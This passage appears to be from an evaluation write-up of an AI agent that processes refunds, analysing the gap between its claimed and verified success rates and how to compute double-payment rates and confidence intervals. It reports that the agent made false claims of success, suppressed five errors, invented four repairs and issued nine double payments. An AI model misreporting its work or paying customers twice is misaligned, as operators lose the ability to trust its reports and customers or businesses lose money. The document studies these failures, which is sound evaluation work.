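The 20-point gap between the claimed and verified rates comes from 18 false claims, a quarter of the agent's 72. The three kinds of false claim need different fixes. An idempotency key would prevent the nine double payments, and the five suppressed errors need a change to the script. For the four invented repairs, the developer should first check whether the harness dropped a call that the model had written. Some of those four customers may have received their money anyway, if the timeout came after the payment posted. In that case, a test that checked only the ledger would count those runs as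 recoveries.

The double-payment rate should also be calculated only over runs in which the service had already posted the first refund, because the agent could not pay twice in the others. Nine double payments in 90 runs is a rate of 10%, but if the service had posted the first refund in only 45 of those runs, the rate is 20%. An operator whose service usually times out after posting should expect a rate closer to 20% than to 10%.

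The verified rate is also uncertain because there were only 90 runs. If the runs are independent, its 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 70%. More runs would narrow this interval, but the tester would still need the missing log to settle the three undecidable cases.
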